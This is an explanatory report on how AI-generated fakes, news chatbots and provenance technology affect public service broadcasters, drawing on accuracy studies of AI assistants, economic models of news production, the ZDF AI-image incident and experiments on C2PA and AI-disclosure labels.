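The changes in attitude may not last or happen again. A follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no detectable effect on concern or trust. SZ took part in a second trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), which ended that October and could show whether the effect on reading and subscriptions replicates.

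### Would a whole country react like newspaper subscribers?

Most SZ readers in the experiment already trusted a news brand before it began. The control group rated its trust in SZ at an average of 2.9 out of 3, and nearly everyone was paying for SZ. People who trust no news outlet have none to turn to when fakes multiply, and those who trust a partisan channel may turn to that, which would push political camps further apart.

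Heavy readers of SZ visited it more often after the AI quiz, but light readers did not, although they became just as concerned about misinformation. This is discouraging for public broadcasters, because the people they most need to win over probably resemble the light readers or people who never read SZ. But visits increased more among readers with less interest in politics, so the effect wasn't limited to news enthusiasts.

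SZ is also a centre-left paper whose readers chose it, while a public broadcaster has to serve people who think it is biased against them. A BBC quiz about AI fakes might make a British conservative who already distrusts its news more wary of the BBC too. And people can't cancel a compulsory household charge, so greater loyalty would help a public broadcaster by increasing use and political support, not by directly raising its income.

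The experiment's only direct finding about public broadcasters is the small loss of trust. It did not measure whether anyone watched more ARD or ZDF.

### When alarm exceeds the effect

Concern about AI fakes can grow much faster than the damage they do. In the SZ experiment, the AI quiz raised concern about six times as much as it lowered trust. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether training helps people spot AI disinformation, cites research showing that people see misinformation online less often than commonly assumed, although public concern is relatively high.

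The measurements of AI text are also somewhat reassuring, because such text is most common on sites that few others link to, and large newspapers publish little of it. NewsGuard's total counts every content farm equally, however few readers it has. But the research on exposure dates from 2022, before convincing AI video, and people may see more fakes now.

Alarm about disinformation can itself do harm. *Echoes of Doubt* warns that a heightened sense of being surrounded by disinformation may reduce political participation and trust in democratic institutions. A voter who has never seen a deepfake could therefore stop believing real footage because of what she has heard about them.

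### Who will still pay for accurate reporting?

People can turn to reliable news only if somebody keeps producing it. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how technology changes the incentive to produce reliable news. The model starts from the public-good problem in news, and Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that it also extends an argument he made with Sanford Grossman in 1980 that nobody would pay to collect information if market prices already reflected all of it.

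In the model, producers can publish truth or lies, and three quantities largely determine what they do:

- λ is the share of people's time with news that goes to platforms and AI tools instead of producers' own sites.
- ω is the share of readers who can tell truth from lies.
- θ is the cost of producing a lie, as a fraction of the cost of producing a true report.

Producers earn money from visits, so they publish less when λ rises. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose some values to illustrate their model, not to match real data. With those values and no lies in the system, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 eventually shrinks the stock of accurate information by about a fifth. If λ rises above roughly 0.5, the stock falls to zero, which they call an information collapse. This happens because new reporting builds on earlier reporting and can't sustain itself when the stock is below a certain level.

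Lies appear when they are cheap and few readers can spot them. In the simplest version of the model, their share of new content is

share of lies = 1 − [ω ÷ (1 − ω) × θ ÷ (1 − θ)]^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people's reading time responds to extra news. If the product in square brackets is above 1, nobody publishes lies. This happens exactly when ω + θ is greater than 1.

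For the fire at the chemical plant, θ was 0.15 before AI, so producers would publish only the truth as long as more than 85% of readers could spot a lie. With AI, θ is about 0.002, so 99.8% of readers would have to spot it. If 90% could, there would be no lies before AI, but with AI, lies would make up more than 99.9% of new content (with σ at 0.5, as in the charts). Most readers would ignore the lies, but true reporting would still fall by about two-thirds at first, because in the model the same producers make both and the lies take up their capacity.

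Such an extreme result should make one look hard at the assumptions. Five of them matter most:

1. Readers don't pay for news.
2. Producers' income depends on visits.
3. Lies are cheaper to produce than the truth.
4. Some readers can't tell them apart.
5. Producers who lie today lose nothing tomorrow.

The third and fourth are realistic. The first leaves out subscriptions, which SZ gained from its AI quiz. The fifth leaves out reputation, the main thing a trusted brand sells. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that adding reputation could be important, and cite the SZ experiment as evidence. Li (2025) points out in a comment on the paper, *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, that readers can't tell how large the effects would be without realistic values for the main quantities. Li suggests treating outlets with verified origins separately from the rest, and making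 lies more expensive through legal liability.

AI could also raise ω by helping readers check what they see. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think AI is more likely to lower it, and the SZ readers' poor scores on fake pictures are consistent with that. Readers can now ask a chatbot whether AI wrote an article and usually get the right answer, but that doesn't tell them whether the article is true.

The model does not include a public broadcaster, but it suggests why one might help. A licence fee doesn't fall when people visit the broadcaster's website less often, so a rise in λ would not directly reduce its reporting. A broadcaster that expects to exist in 20 years also has a reputation to protect. In the model, however, each producer earns less when others publish more, so extra public reporting could displace some private reporting. A steady income also would not stop AI tools from coming between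 the broadcaster and its audience, so even if it kept reporting, fewer and fewer people might know whose work they were relying on.

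## What happens when people get public service news through AI assistants?

AI assistants now answer most simple questions about the news correctly, but their longer answers often contain a mistake. Readers also may not notice whose reporting the answers rely on. Public broadcasters must therefore choose between letting AI companies use their journalism, which spreads it but may hide who produced it, and blocking the companies, which leaves the assistants to answer from other sources.

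### Who uses chatbots for news

In early 2026, 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The share was 17% among people aged 18 to 24 and 5% in the oldest age group. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that chatbot use for news is not rising in Britain and the United States.

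These figures cover chatbots that people open on purpose, such as ChatGPT, but not the AI summaries that search engines put above their links, which many people read without asking for them.

20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news in general. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. Using a chatbot may make people trust it, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, probably because people seldom come across a chatbot's news by accident.

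Chatbot users tend to be keen on news and are more common at the political extremes. About 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right use chatbots for news. This could help public broadcasters reach some of their critics. Someone who would never open the BBC's website might still read its findings in a chatbot's answer, although they might not know the findings came from the BBC.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, which is the most common use. About a third ask for the latest news or a summary, and 33% ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a source is. Someone deciding whether to believe a public broadcaster may therefore get the answer from a technology company. Such a second opinion could be useful in Hungary, where the government controlled public television for years, but the assistant's answer depends on what it has learned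 from. A recent study in *Nature* found that AI models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls so much of the Chinese text they learn from.

### What journalists found in 2025

The most detailed test of how assistants handle public broadcasters' news is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the EBU and the BBC led together. Twenty-two public service media organisations in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. The study had four steps:

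1. The organisers chose 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Some broadcasters added questions about their own country.
2. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.
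3. The broadcasters' journalists, 271 in all, rated 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked accuracy, sourcing and context, whether the answer kept opinion apart from fact, and whether it put opinions in the broadcaster's mouth.
4. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing faults, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, affected 31%. Major errors of fact or quotation affected 20%. In total, 81% of answers had at least one problem, significant or minor.

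The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had significant problems. The accuracy column leaves out misquotation and comes from the study's published counts.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

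Gemini did worst overall because of its sourcing, though it had the fewest serious factual errors. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it attributed information to a source incorrectly or in a way that was impossible to check. For instance, it would write "according to CBC News" but link only to other outlets.

Some of the errors were basic. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked who the pope was, Copilot named Francis, who had died the month before, and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

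Other errors could damage the broadcaster's reputation. Sweden's SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, and Gemini listed SVT among the critics who say he has undermined democratic institutions. SVT called this "deeply troubling", because it had never taken that position. A Sweden Democrat who already thinks SVT is biased could take the answer as proof.

Assistants had improved since the BBC ran a smaller test of the same four products in December 2024. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be chance. The fall in serious accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance, since the BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The two rounds also used different questions, and the second had fewer about developing stories, which are hard for assistants.

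### How much weight the study can bear

The journalists had a reason to be strict, because they worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for attention and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also rated no human-written articles, so we can't tell from the study how often a newspaper's summary of the same events would have failed. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Assistants may be worse in some languages, but some journalists were probably also harsher than others.

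The prompt may have caused some of the faults. It began with "Use NPR sources where possible", which few people would write, and the EBU suggests that this request may have led Gemini to name broadcasters it had not used. Without Gemini, the overall figure drops from 45% to about 34%.

None of this accounts for the error about the pope, and project teams also checked that there was clear evidence for every significant problem. But the study tested free products from mid-2025. ChatGPT, for example, ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, so the 45% figure doesn't describe today's assistants.

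### How accurate are assistants in 2026?

Four tests from 2026 give a more current picture, and the results depend heavily on what the testers asked.

Assistants do best on short factual questions. For two weeks in February, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on 150 multiple-choice questions a day, written from that day's BBC News stories. The three best systems got between 93.7% and 95.6% right. The questions covered exact figures, names and places in six regional services, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. However, the right answer was always among the options, which is easier than answering a reader's open question.

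*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gives an example of the kind of mistake that remains. Asked about a mass shooting in British Columbia, GPT-5 answered that five of the nine dead were children and cited *People* magazine's website. The news article on which the question was based reported six. A reader would have had no reason to suspect that another outlet had a different number.

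*Introducing NewsBench*, by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reports on 12,542 answers from four chatbots. About 30% had at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Longer answers did worse. Nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

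These results conflict less with the February test than they seem to. If a chatbot gets each fact right 95% of the time and a typical answer contains seven facts, the chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so about three answers in ten will contain an error. (This assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.) Many of these errors are small, like a share price that is off by a few dollars. Forum AI used AI judges, which agreed with its human experts 86% of the time, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large gap between ChatGPT and Grok.

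Almost a quarter of the answers also failed Forum AI's neutrality test. Slanted answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually favored the left, while Grok's usually favored the right. If people choose assistants that suit their politics, they could get the same broadcaster's reporting with different slants.

Assistants were fairly good at resisting propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), done with NewsGuard, used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. Each story became two questions, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. In July, six leading chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant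 link on the first page repeated the falsehood.

The AI summaries in search engines did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. That is fair for everyday use, but people are likely to ask such questions when a rumour is spreading, which is when they most need a reliable answer.

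Assistants also have trouble keeping up with changes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented old figures as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a separate exercise in August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published fact-checks of them.

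People who ask a leading assistant a simple question about today's news will therefore usually get the right answer. They should be more careful with long answers, answers about recently changed rules, and the summaries at the top of search pages. The 2026 tests can't show how far the broadcasters' 45% figure has fallen, because they used different questions and standards. They also provide little evidence on whether assistants still attribute claims to broadcasters that never made them.

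### Whose reporting do assistants use?

About four-fifths of the answers in the broadcasters' study referred to the broadcaster named in the prompt. The share was roughly two-thirds for ChatGPT and nine-tenths for Perplexity. It is probably lower when people ask a question without naming an outlet, as they ordinarily do.

Assistants often get public service reporting second-hand. Radio-Canada, the French-language arm of Canada's public broadcaster, found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia relies a good deal on public broadcasters, so their work can still reach readers, but usually without their name. Assistants also sometimes cite the wrong material from a broadcaster. ARD complained that they cited comments from its user forums instead of its articles, and Gemini used a satirical Radio France programme to answer a serious question about Elon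 Musk.

AI assistants also regularly cite less trustworthy sources. About 15% of the answers in Forum AI's test cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet, as did 35% of the answers on foreign policy. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, in an answer about what form of government the United States has. More than 45% of all answers cited a commercial source such as a retailer or an investment bank. NewsGuard found that Copilot had repeated a false story from AmigoNews.net, part of a network of fake news sites, about a petition against Taiwan's president.

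A citation doesn't always mean that the assistant is presenting the source's claims as true, since it may cite Chinese state media to explain what China's government says. In the NPR test, AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them, so much of the problem may come from what is available on the web. Propaganda is free to read, while many good newspapers charge for access and many public broadcasters block AI companies.

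### Block the assistants or let them in?

A website can ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages, not to visit, or it can block them. Many of the broadcasters in the 2025 study use these measures and lifted them only for the test, so assistants may normally have less public service news to work with than they had in the study.

Suppose NRK discovers that the drinking water in a Norwegian town is contaminated. If it blocks AI companies, the following is likely to happen:

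1. NRK keeps control of its article. An AI company that wants to use it has to ask, and perhaps pay.
2. People in the town ask an assistant whether the water is safe, and the assistant answers anyway. In the broadcasters' study, assistants refused only 0.5% of questions.
3. The assistant relies on whatever else it can find, such as a rival's summary, an old page from the water company or a rumour on a forum. A working paper that NPR describes found that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce and doubtful ones plentiful.
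4. The reader can't tell that NRK's report is missing. She may even conclude that NRK ignored the story. Assistants wrongly told some broadcasters in the study that they had published nothing on a subject, and they gave NRK links to articles on its site that had never existed. NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted them.

Blocking AI assistants protects NRK's work but may leave some of the public worse informed. A commercial newspaper can accept that because it owes its reporting only to its customers, but NRK has a duty to serve everyone, including people who get their news from chatbots.

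If NRK gives AI assistants access to its news, more people will get the right warning about their water, but most of them may never visit NRK. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. In Britain, the figure for chatbots was 1%. The chatbot figures are low mainly because few people use chatbots for news. Across the 27 markets, 9% did, so nearly half of those users said they regularly click through, though they may well exaggerate how often they do.

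The *Financial Times* says its traffic from search has fallen by 25% to 30%. A similar fall wouldn't directly cut NRK's income, but it could weaken public support for the broadcaster. If people in the town take NRK's warning for the assistant's own words, they will credit the assistant, and NRK will find it harder to explain why they should pay for its work.

People may also blame the broadcaster when the assistant is wrong. In a survey by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, which the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People often mispredict their own reactions, and most would never discover the summary's errors. But broadcasters still face this risk, because 15% of the answers that cited a participating broadcaster seriously misreported what it had published.

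Losing the broadcaster's name may help in one case. A Briton who distrusts the BBC might reject a report with its logo but accept the same facts from a chatbot. He would then be better informed, though he might stop believing the facts if he asked the chatbot where they came from. The BBC would still be no closer to being a source that both he and his opponents accept.

### Licences and bargaining

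A licence could avoid some of these problems. The AI company gets access, and in return it pays, links to the original article and agrees to fix errors. Commercial publishers including the *Financial Times* and the German company Axel Springer have signed such agreements with OpenAI.

The public has already paid for public broadcasters' reporting, so charging AI companies for it as well can look greedy. But if broadcasters give it away, AI companies have less reason to pay private newspapers for similar reports. An exclusive deal with one AI company would be worse, because people who used a different assistant would lose access to news they had helped fund.

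A single broadcaster has little bargaining power because the assistant can usually find the same story elsewhere. Suppose five newsrooms cover Norwegian politics, and an AI company would lose £1 million a year if it couldn't use any of them but only £50,000 if it couldn't use one. Negotiating separately, the newsrooms could get at most £50,000 each, or £250,000 in total, whereas together they could ask for up to £1 million. Danish publishers formed an organisation in 2021 to bargain jointly with technology companies.

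Joint bargaining by newsrooms should work best in small languages, where an assistant has few other sources. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and any newsroom that signs its own deal weakens the others' bargaining position. An AI company may also decide that a small market isn't worth the price and answer without using any of the newsrooms' reporting.

### Copyright and competition law

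Some broadcasters have sued AI companies or threatened to. CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations that have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The EBU says the lawsuit may explain why ChatGPT relied so much on Wikipedia when Radio-Canada tested it. In June 2025 the BBC threatened to sue Perplexity, accusing it of reproducing BBC articles word for word. Perplexity rejected the accusation.

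Copyright protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it, so it gives a broadcaster only limited help. If NRK reveals that a town's water is contaminated, anyone may repeat that in their own words. A company whose AI assistant does so might not have to pay NRK or even credit it.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy material for automated analysis if they have lawful access to it, unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable form. This gives European broadcasters a legal basis for blocking such copying, but they have to object themselves, and a block on a broadcaster's own site does not cover copies on other sites.

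Google is a special problem because a publisher that blocks its search crawler to stay out of its AI summaries also drops out of ordinary search results. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for how Google treats publishers, including in its AI summaries. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of those summaries. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI answers without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse.

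These cases are about consent and payment. They could put a broadcaster in a better position to stay out of AI answers, but they don't require an assistant to use its reporting or represent it accurately.

### Should assistants have to name public broadcasters, or favour them?

An attribution rule would require an assistant to name and link to the outlet whose reporting it uses. The EBU wants an agreed format with prominent links, and wants AI companies to publish regular accuracy results for each language and market. Barbara Massing, director-general of the German international broadcaster DW, argues in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that without proper attribution, media organisations lose the ability to produce good journalism.

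An attribution rule would help readers only if the attributions were correct. Perplexity told Czech Radio that "according to Czech Radio" the law prohibits surrogacy. Czech law doesn't regulate surrogacy, and naming the broadcaster made the answer worse. The rule would therefore need to let broadcasters get false claims about their reporting corrected quickly, as people already can with a newspaper.

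A prominence rule goes further and makes public service news easy to find. EU law allows member states to require this for broadcasting services of general interest, and Britain's Media Act 2024 requires it for public service broadcasters' apps on internet-connected televisions. In July 2025 Ofcom recommended extending prominence rules to YouTube. These rules are designed for menus and lists, where a regulator can see whether the BBC is near the top. An assistant gives one answer, so a regulator would have to say when the assistant should consult the BBC and how much weight to give its reporting, which comes close to regulating the content of the answer.

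By mid-2026, public broadcasters were still asking for such protection from AI companies. In July, the EBU called for AI rules that recognise public service media as anchors of trust and make AI companies responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Luis Jiménez of the EBU said AI companies hide the bylines and editorial principles that let audiences hold journalists to account.

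The strongest objection to a prominence rule is that governments have captured public broadcasters before. A law telling assistants to favour whichever outlet was officially the public broadcaster would have made them promote TVP under PiS and Hungarian public television under Orbán. The rule would have to depend on editorial independence, and somebody other than the government would have to judge it. The rule could also hurt an independent broadcaster, because people who resent paying for the BBC may resent it more if the law also puts it in their chatbot.

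Either rule would also take a lot of work to enforce. Journalists in the 2025 study said that checking a single answer could take several hours, and assistants change too often for one check to stay valid. AI judges like Forum AI's can rate thousands of answers, but their ratings differ from those of human experts about one time in seven, which is too often to fine a company based on those ratings alone. A regulator could use AI judges to flag suspicious answers for people to check.

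## How can public broadcasters use AI and expose AI fakes without losing trust?

Public broadcasters probably risk little trust when AI does work that a journalist can check against an original, such as translating a finished report. They risk a lot when they use AI material in place of evidence, as Germany's ZDF discovered in February 2026. Signing real footage and labelling AI use can both help, but a valid signature doesn't make a report true, and readers tend to trust a labelled article slightly less.

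### Checking suspect videos

DW's fact-checkers test clips that spread on social media. They found that AI had made two clips that seemed to show officers from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, in a university classroom and at a school football match. They look for distorted logos, unnatural body movements and people who don't react to what is happening around them. The classroom clip also carried the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

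These clues may not last, because anyone can crop out a logo and newer generators make fewer mistakes. Some misleading videos also contain no AI. *What is Media Provenance?*, from the news media technical standards body IPTC, gives the example of ten-year-old footage of electoral fraud in one country passed off as evidence of fraud in another country's current election. An AI detector would correctly classify the footage as real. Checkers therefore also have to work out where and when a clip was filmed, which takes longer.

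Broadcasters can share this work. In 2025 the EBU launched Eurovision News Spotlight, a network for fact-checking and open-source investigation, according to Advanced Television. A small broadcaster that can't afford a specialist in American police uniforms may be able to get help from another broadcaster's. But fact-checks often don't reach the people who saw the fake.

### The fake arrest on ZDF

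On 15 February 2026, ZDF's evening news programme *heute journal* reported on children's fear of ICE raids. One scene, in which supposed ICE officers separated a mother from her children, was AI-generated and had a visible Sora watermark, according to heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*. Another scene, of an officer leading a child away, was real but showed the 2022 arrest of a teenager who had threatened a school shooting.

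ZDF's explanation changed during the week. On Monday it blamed a "technical error", saying a label marking the images as AI-generated was lost when the report was transferred, heise online reports. On Tuesday it said the scene should not have run without a label and context, and its head of news apologised on camera. Heise online's *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach* reports that ZDF then acknowledged its rules don't allow AI-generated images of people or events in news at all, so a label would not have made the scene acceptable.

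On Friday ZDF recalled the New York correspondent it held responsible (The Local, *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images*, 2026). It also admitted that the programme's final editors should have spotted the AI scene and that nobody had properly checked the older clip. ZDF later gave its television council a plan for AI training, stricter checks on sources and more use of its own footage, according to Particle News' *ZDF unveils five-point plan after AI imagery failures in heute journal*.

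The effect on trust in ZDF is unclear. The Reuters Institute carried out its 2026 survey in January and February, overlapping with the broadcast, so the survey can't provide a clean before-and-after comparison. The mistake was awkward politically as well as professionally. Both scenes made a right-wing American government look worse, which suits critics who say German public television leans left. Brussels Signal (2026) called ZDF "the state broadcaster" in its report on the affair. That is wrong by the definitions used here, but viewers who already believe it can now cite ZDF's mistake as a good example.

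### Translation and simpler language

AI can also help a broadcaster reach people who can't easily follow its news. DW is working with Lesan AI, an Ethiopian start-up, on AI tools for Amharic. About 57 million people speak the language, but no suitable commercial product existed, according to EBU's *tech-i* (2026). The project team calls Amharic "low-interest" rather than "low-resource", meaning that companies have neglected it. This is a good use of public money because the market hasn't met the need and the journalism already exists.

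ZDF uses AI to turn news texts into Easy Language, a simplified form of German for an audience that the EBU estimates at 16 to 20 million people. ZDF's reviewers disagreed about when a simplified text becomes inaccurate. For example, a news text might say that a court "provisionally suspended" a deportation. "The court stopped the deportation" is easier to read, but it leaves out that the court may still allow it. An AI system can produce either version in a second, but an editor still has to choose between them.

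### Answering from the archive

A broadcaster could also build an assistant that answers only from its own reporting. The assistant would search the archive for relevant passages, pass them to a language model with instructions to use nothing else, and link to each source. Users would know whose journalism the answers came from, which they often don't with a commercial chatbot.

Broadcasters are building the search tools this would need, though finding the right passage is only part of the work. The BBC and the Swiss broadcaster SRG SSR have presented systems that search by meaning as well as by exact words. France Télévisions' medIAenrich splits programmes into sequences and describes each one from its pictures and sound. EBU members will be able to use it without paying to license it.

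An assistant limited to reliable sources can still misuse them. In the EBU's test of commercial assistants, Copilot accurately cited a 2023 CBC article for its answer that NATO had 30 members, although NATO had 32 by the time of the test. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. An archive assistant would need to detect when an article is out of date and tell users when it has found nothing.

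### How a signature travels with a video

In April 2022 a video with the BBC's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station. The BBC had not made the video. Laura Ellis, its head of technology forecasting, told IBC that all the BBC could do was tweet denials.

Provenance technology approaches the problem from the other side, by helping broadcasters prove which videos are theirs. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of media and technology organisations behind it. It works in four steps:

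1. **Capture.** The camera calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. It signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key.
2. **Editing.** The editing software records what the editor changed, keeps the camera's record, and signs a new hash for the edited file.
3. **Publication.** The broadcaster adds its identity. Since early 2025 the core C2PA signature has identified only the tool that made it, so a publisher needs a second signature to show who stands behind the video, as IPTC explains.
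4. **Viewing.** The video player recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the publisher's certificate against a list of verified news organisations. If everything matches, a small "CR" logo appears, and the viewer can open the record.

CBC/Radio-Canada and the EBU demonstrated the whole chain in Toronto in April 2026, from a Sony camera to an open-source player.

Routine use of C2PA signing is still new. France Télévisions was the world's first news provider to sign its daily news regularly, according to IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA*. It publishes signed versions of its 1pm and 8pm bulletins on a special page. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* also names the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Germany's WDR as participants, but participants don't have to sign everything they publish. The BBC, for example, has tried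 signing on a small number of articles.

### Where the chain breaks

The cryptography works well, but the provenance record often gets lost before a video reaches the viewer. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* reports that older newsroom tools strip the record, and that converting a video to another format changes the file so its hash no longer matches. Most production systems can't yet preserve the chain from camera to viewer. Social networks routinely convert uploaded videos, so a signed bulletin can lose its proof where people are most likely to see fakes. Even on its own site, France Télévisions had to begin with ordinary downloads because signing didn't yet work with streaming (EBU's *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* (2025)).

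Much genuine footage will never have a signature, and this could become a bigger problem as signing spreads. Suppose 1,000 clips of a protest circulate, 900 of them genuine and 100 fakes without a valid signature. If 2% of the genuine clips are signed, 882 of the 982 unsigned clips are genuine, or 90%, so a missing signature is little reason to suspect a clip. If 95% are signed, only 45 of the 145 unsigned clips are genuine, or 31%. Viewers would be right to suspect unsigned clips, but the 45 genuine ones might come from witnesses with old phones, or from protesters who removed the signed record so that the police couldn't trace them.

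A signature also doesn't show whether a report is accurate. ZDF could have signed the *heute journal* report with the fake arrest, and the report would have passed every check. TVP could have signed its bulletins under PiS. IPTC's list confirms only that a news organisation is who it claims to be. That confirmation would have helped people reject the fake BBC video if they had learned to expect a signature on real BBC videos.

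### Do viewers trust signed pictures?

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested provenance labels in late 2024 with 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*). Everyone saw previews of news articles from one highly trusted outlet, such as NRK or the BBC, and one less trusted outlet, such as *The Sun*. Some previews had no label, and others had one of three versions below the picture.

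Trust in the outlet averaged 3.9 on a seven-point scale without a label. It was 0.13 points higher with a logo alone, 0.29 higher with details such as the source, date and place, and 0.50 higher with a full account of checks and edits. In the United States the logo alone made no difference. The effect did not vary detectably with people's politics. This is encouraging for broadcasters that the right distrusts, but most of the articles were about uncontroversial financial news.

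This result calls for caution because participants answered questions about where each picture came from just before they rated the outlet, so they could hardly miss the label, whereas many people would miss it on a real news site. Trattner and colleagues also had to make up some of the details in the labels, including placeholder text about edits, and trust rose anyway. People were responding to the look of a record that nobody had verified, and someone who makes fakes can draw a convincing label too. Only a player or browser that checks the signature itself can tell a real label from a fake one.

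Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from provenance labels than trusted ones did. Such labels may therefore make people trust news pictures more without making a public broadcaster stand out. In an earlier social media experiment that Trattner and colleagues cite, labels helped people spot manipulated content but also lowered their trust in credible sources.

### What happens when news carries an AI label

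Labels that disclose the use of AI tend to reduce trust. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon showed each American participant one of three AI-written articles from an invented news outlet, with or without an AI label and with or without a list of sources. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative British sample an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Half the participants saw a note at the end saying ChatGPT had generated it.

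Both experiments described the articles as AI-generated, but newsrooms more often use AI for part of the work. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-line note about AI assistance against a paragraph that also described the human checks and gave an address for reporting errors.

| Study | People | Label | Effect | Did listing sources help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
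| Toff and Simon | 1,483 | AI-generated | Trust in the outlet 5.5 out of 10, against 5.9 without a label | Yes, it removed most of the loss |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 | Generated by ChatGPT | Perceived accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale | Not tested |
| Prajod and colleagues | 34 | One line | No loss of trust | Not tested |
| Prajod and colleagues | 34 | Detailed | Trust in lifestyle articles 9.2 out of 15, against 9.9 without a label; no change for politics | Not tested |

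The losses of trust are small. In Toff and Simon's experiment, people trusted the outlet less when its articles were labelled, but they did not think the articles were less accurate or fair. Trust fell most among people who trusted news most and knew most about how journalists work, so a public broadcaster might lose trust mainly among its most loyal viewers. But the outlet in the experiment was fictional, and people may be more forgiving of one they know.

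Wang and colleagues found that the label had less effect on people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. They ran the experiment in mid-2024, when many Britons had barely heard of the technology, so the penalty may be smaller now. They did not ask whether people trusted the BBC less.

The results on detailed labels are only suggestive, because 18 people saw them. People said they would subscribe in 28% of sessions with detailed labels, compared with 50% without labels. Every participant read the unlabelled articles first, so boredom may explain some of the fall. Yet 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed version. The researchers excluded six other people because they had not noticed or read a label, despite being told to.

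### Is it safer to say nothing?

More than 80% of Toff and Simon's participants wanted news organisations to disclose their use of AI, but organisations that do so seem to lose trust as a result. Making disclosure compulsory might not help. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed using AI lost trust, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

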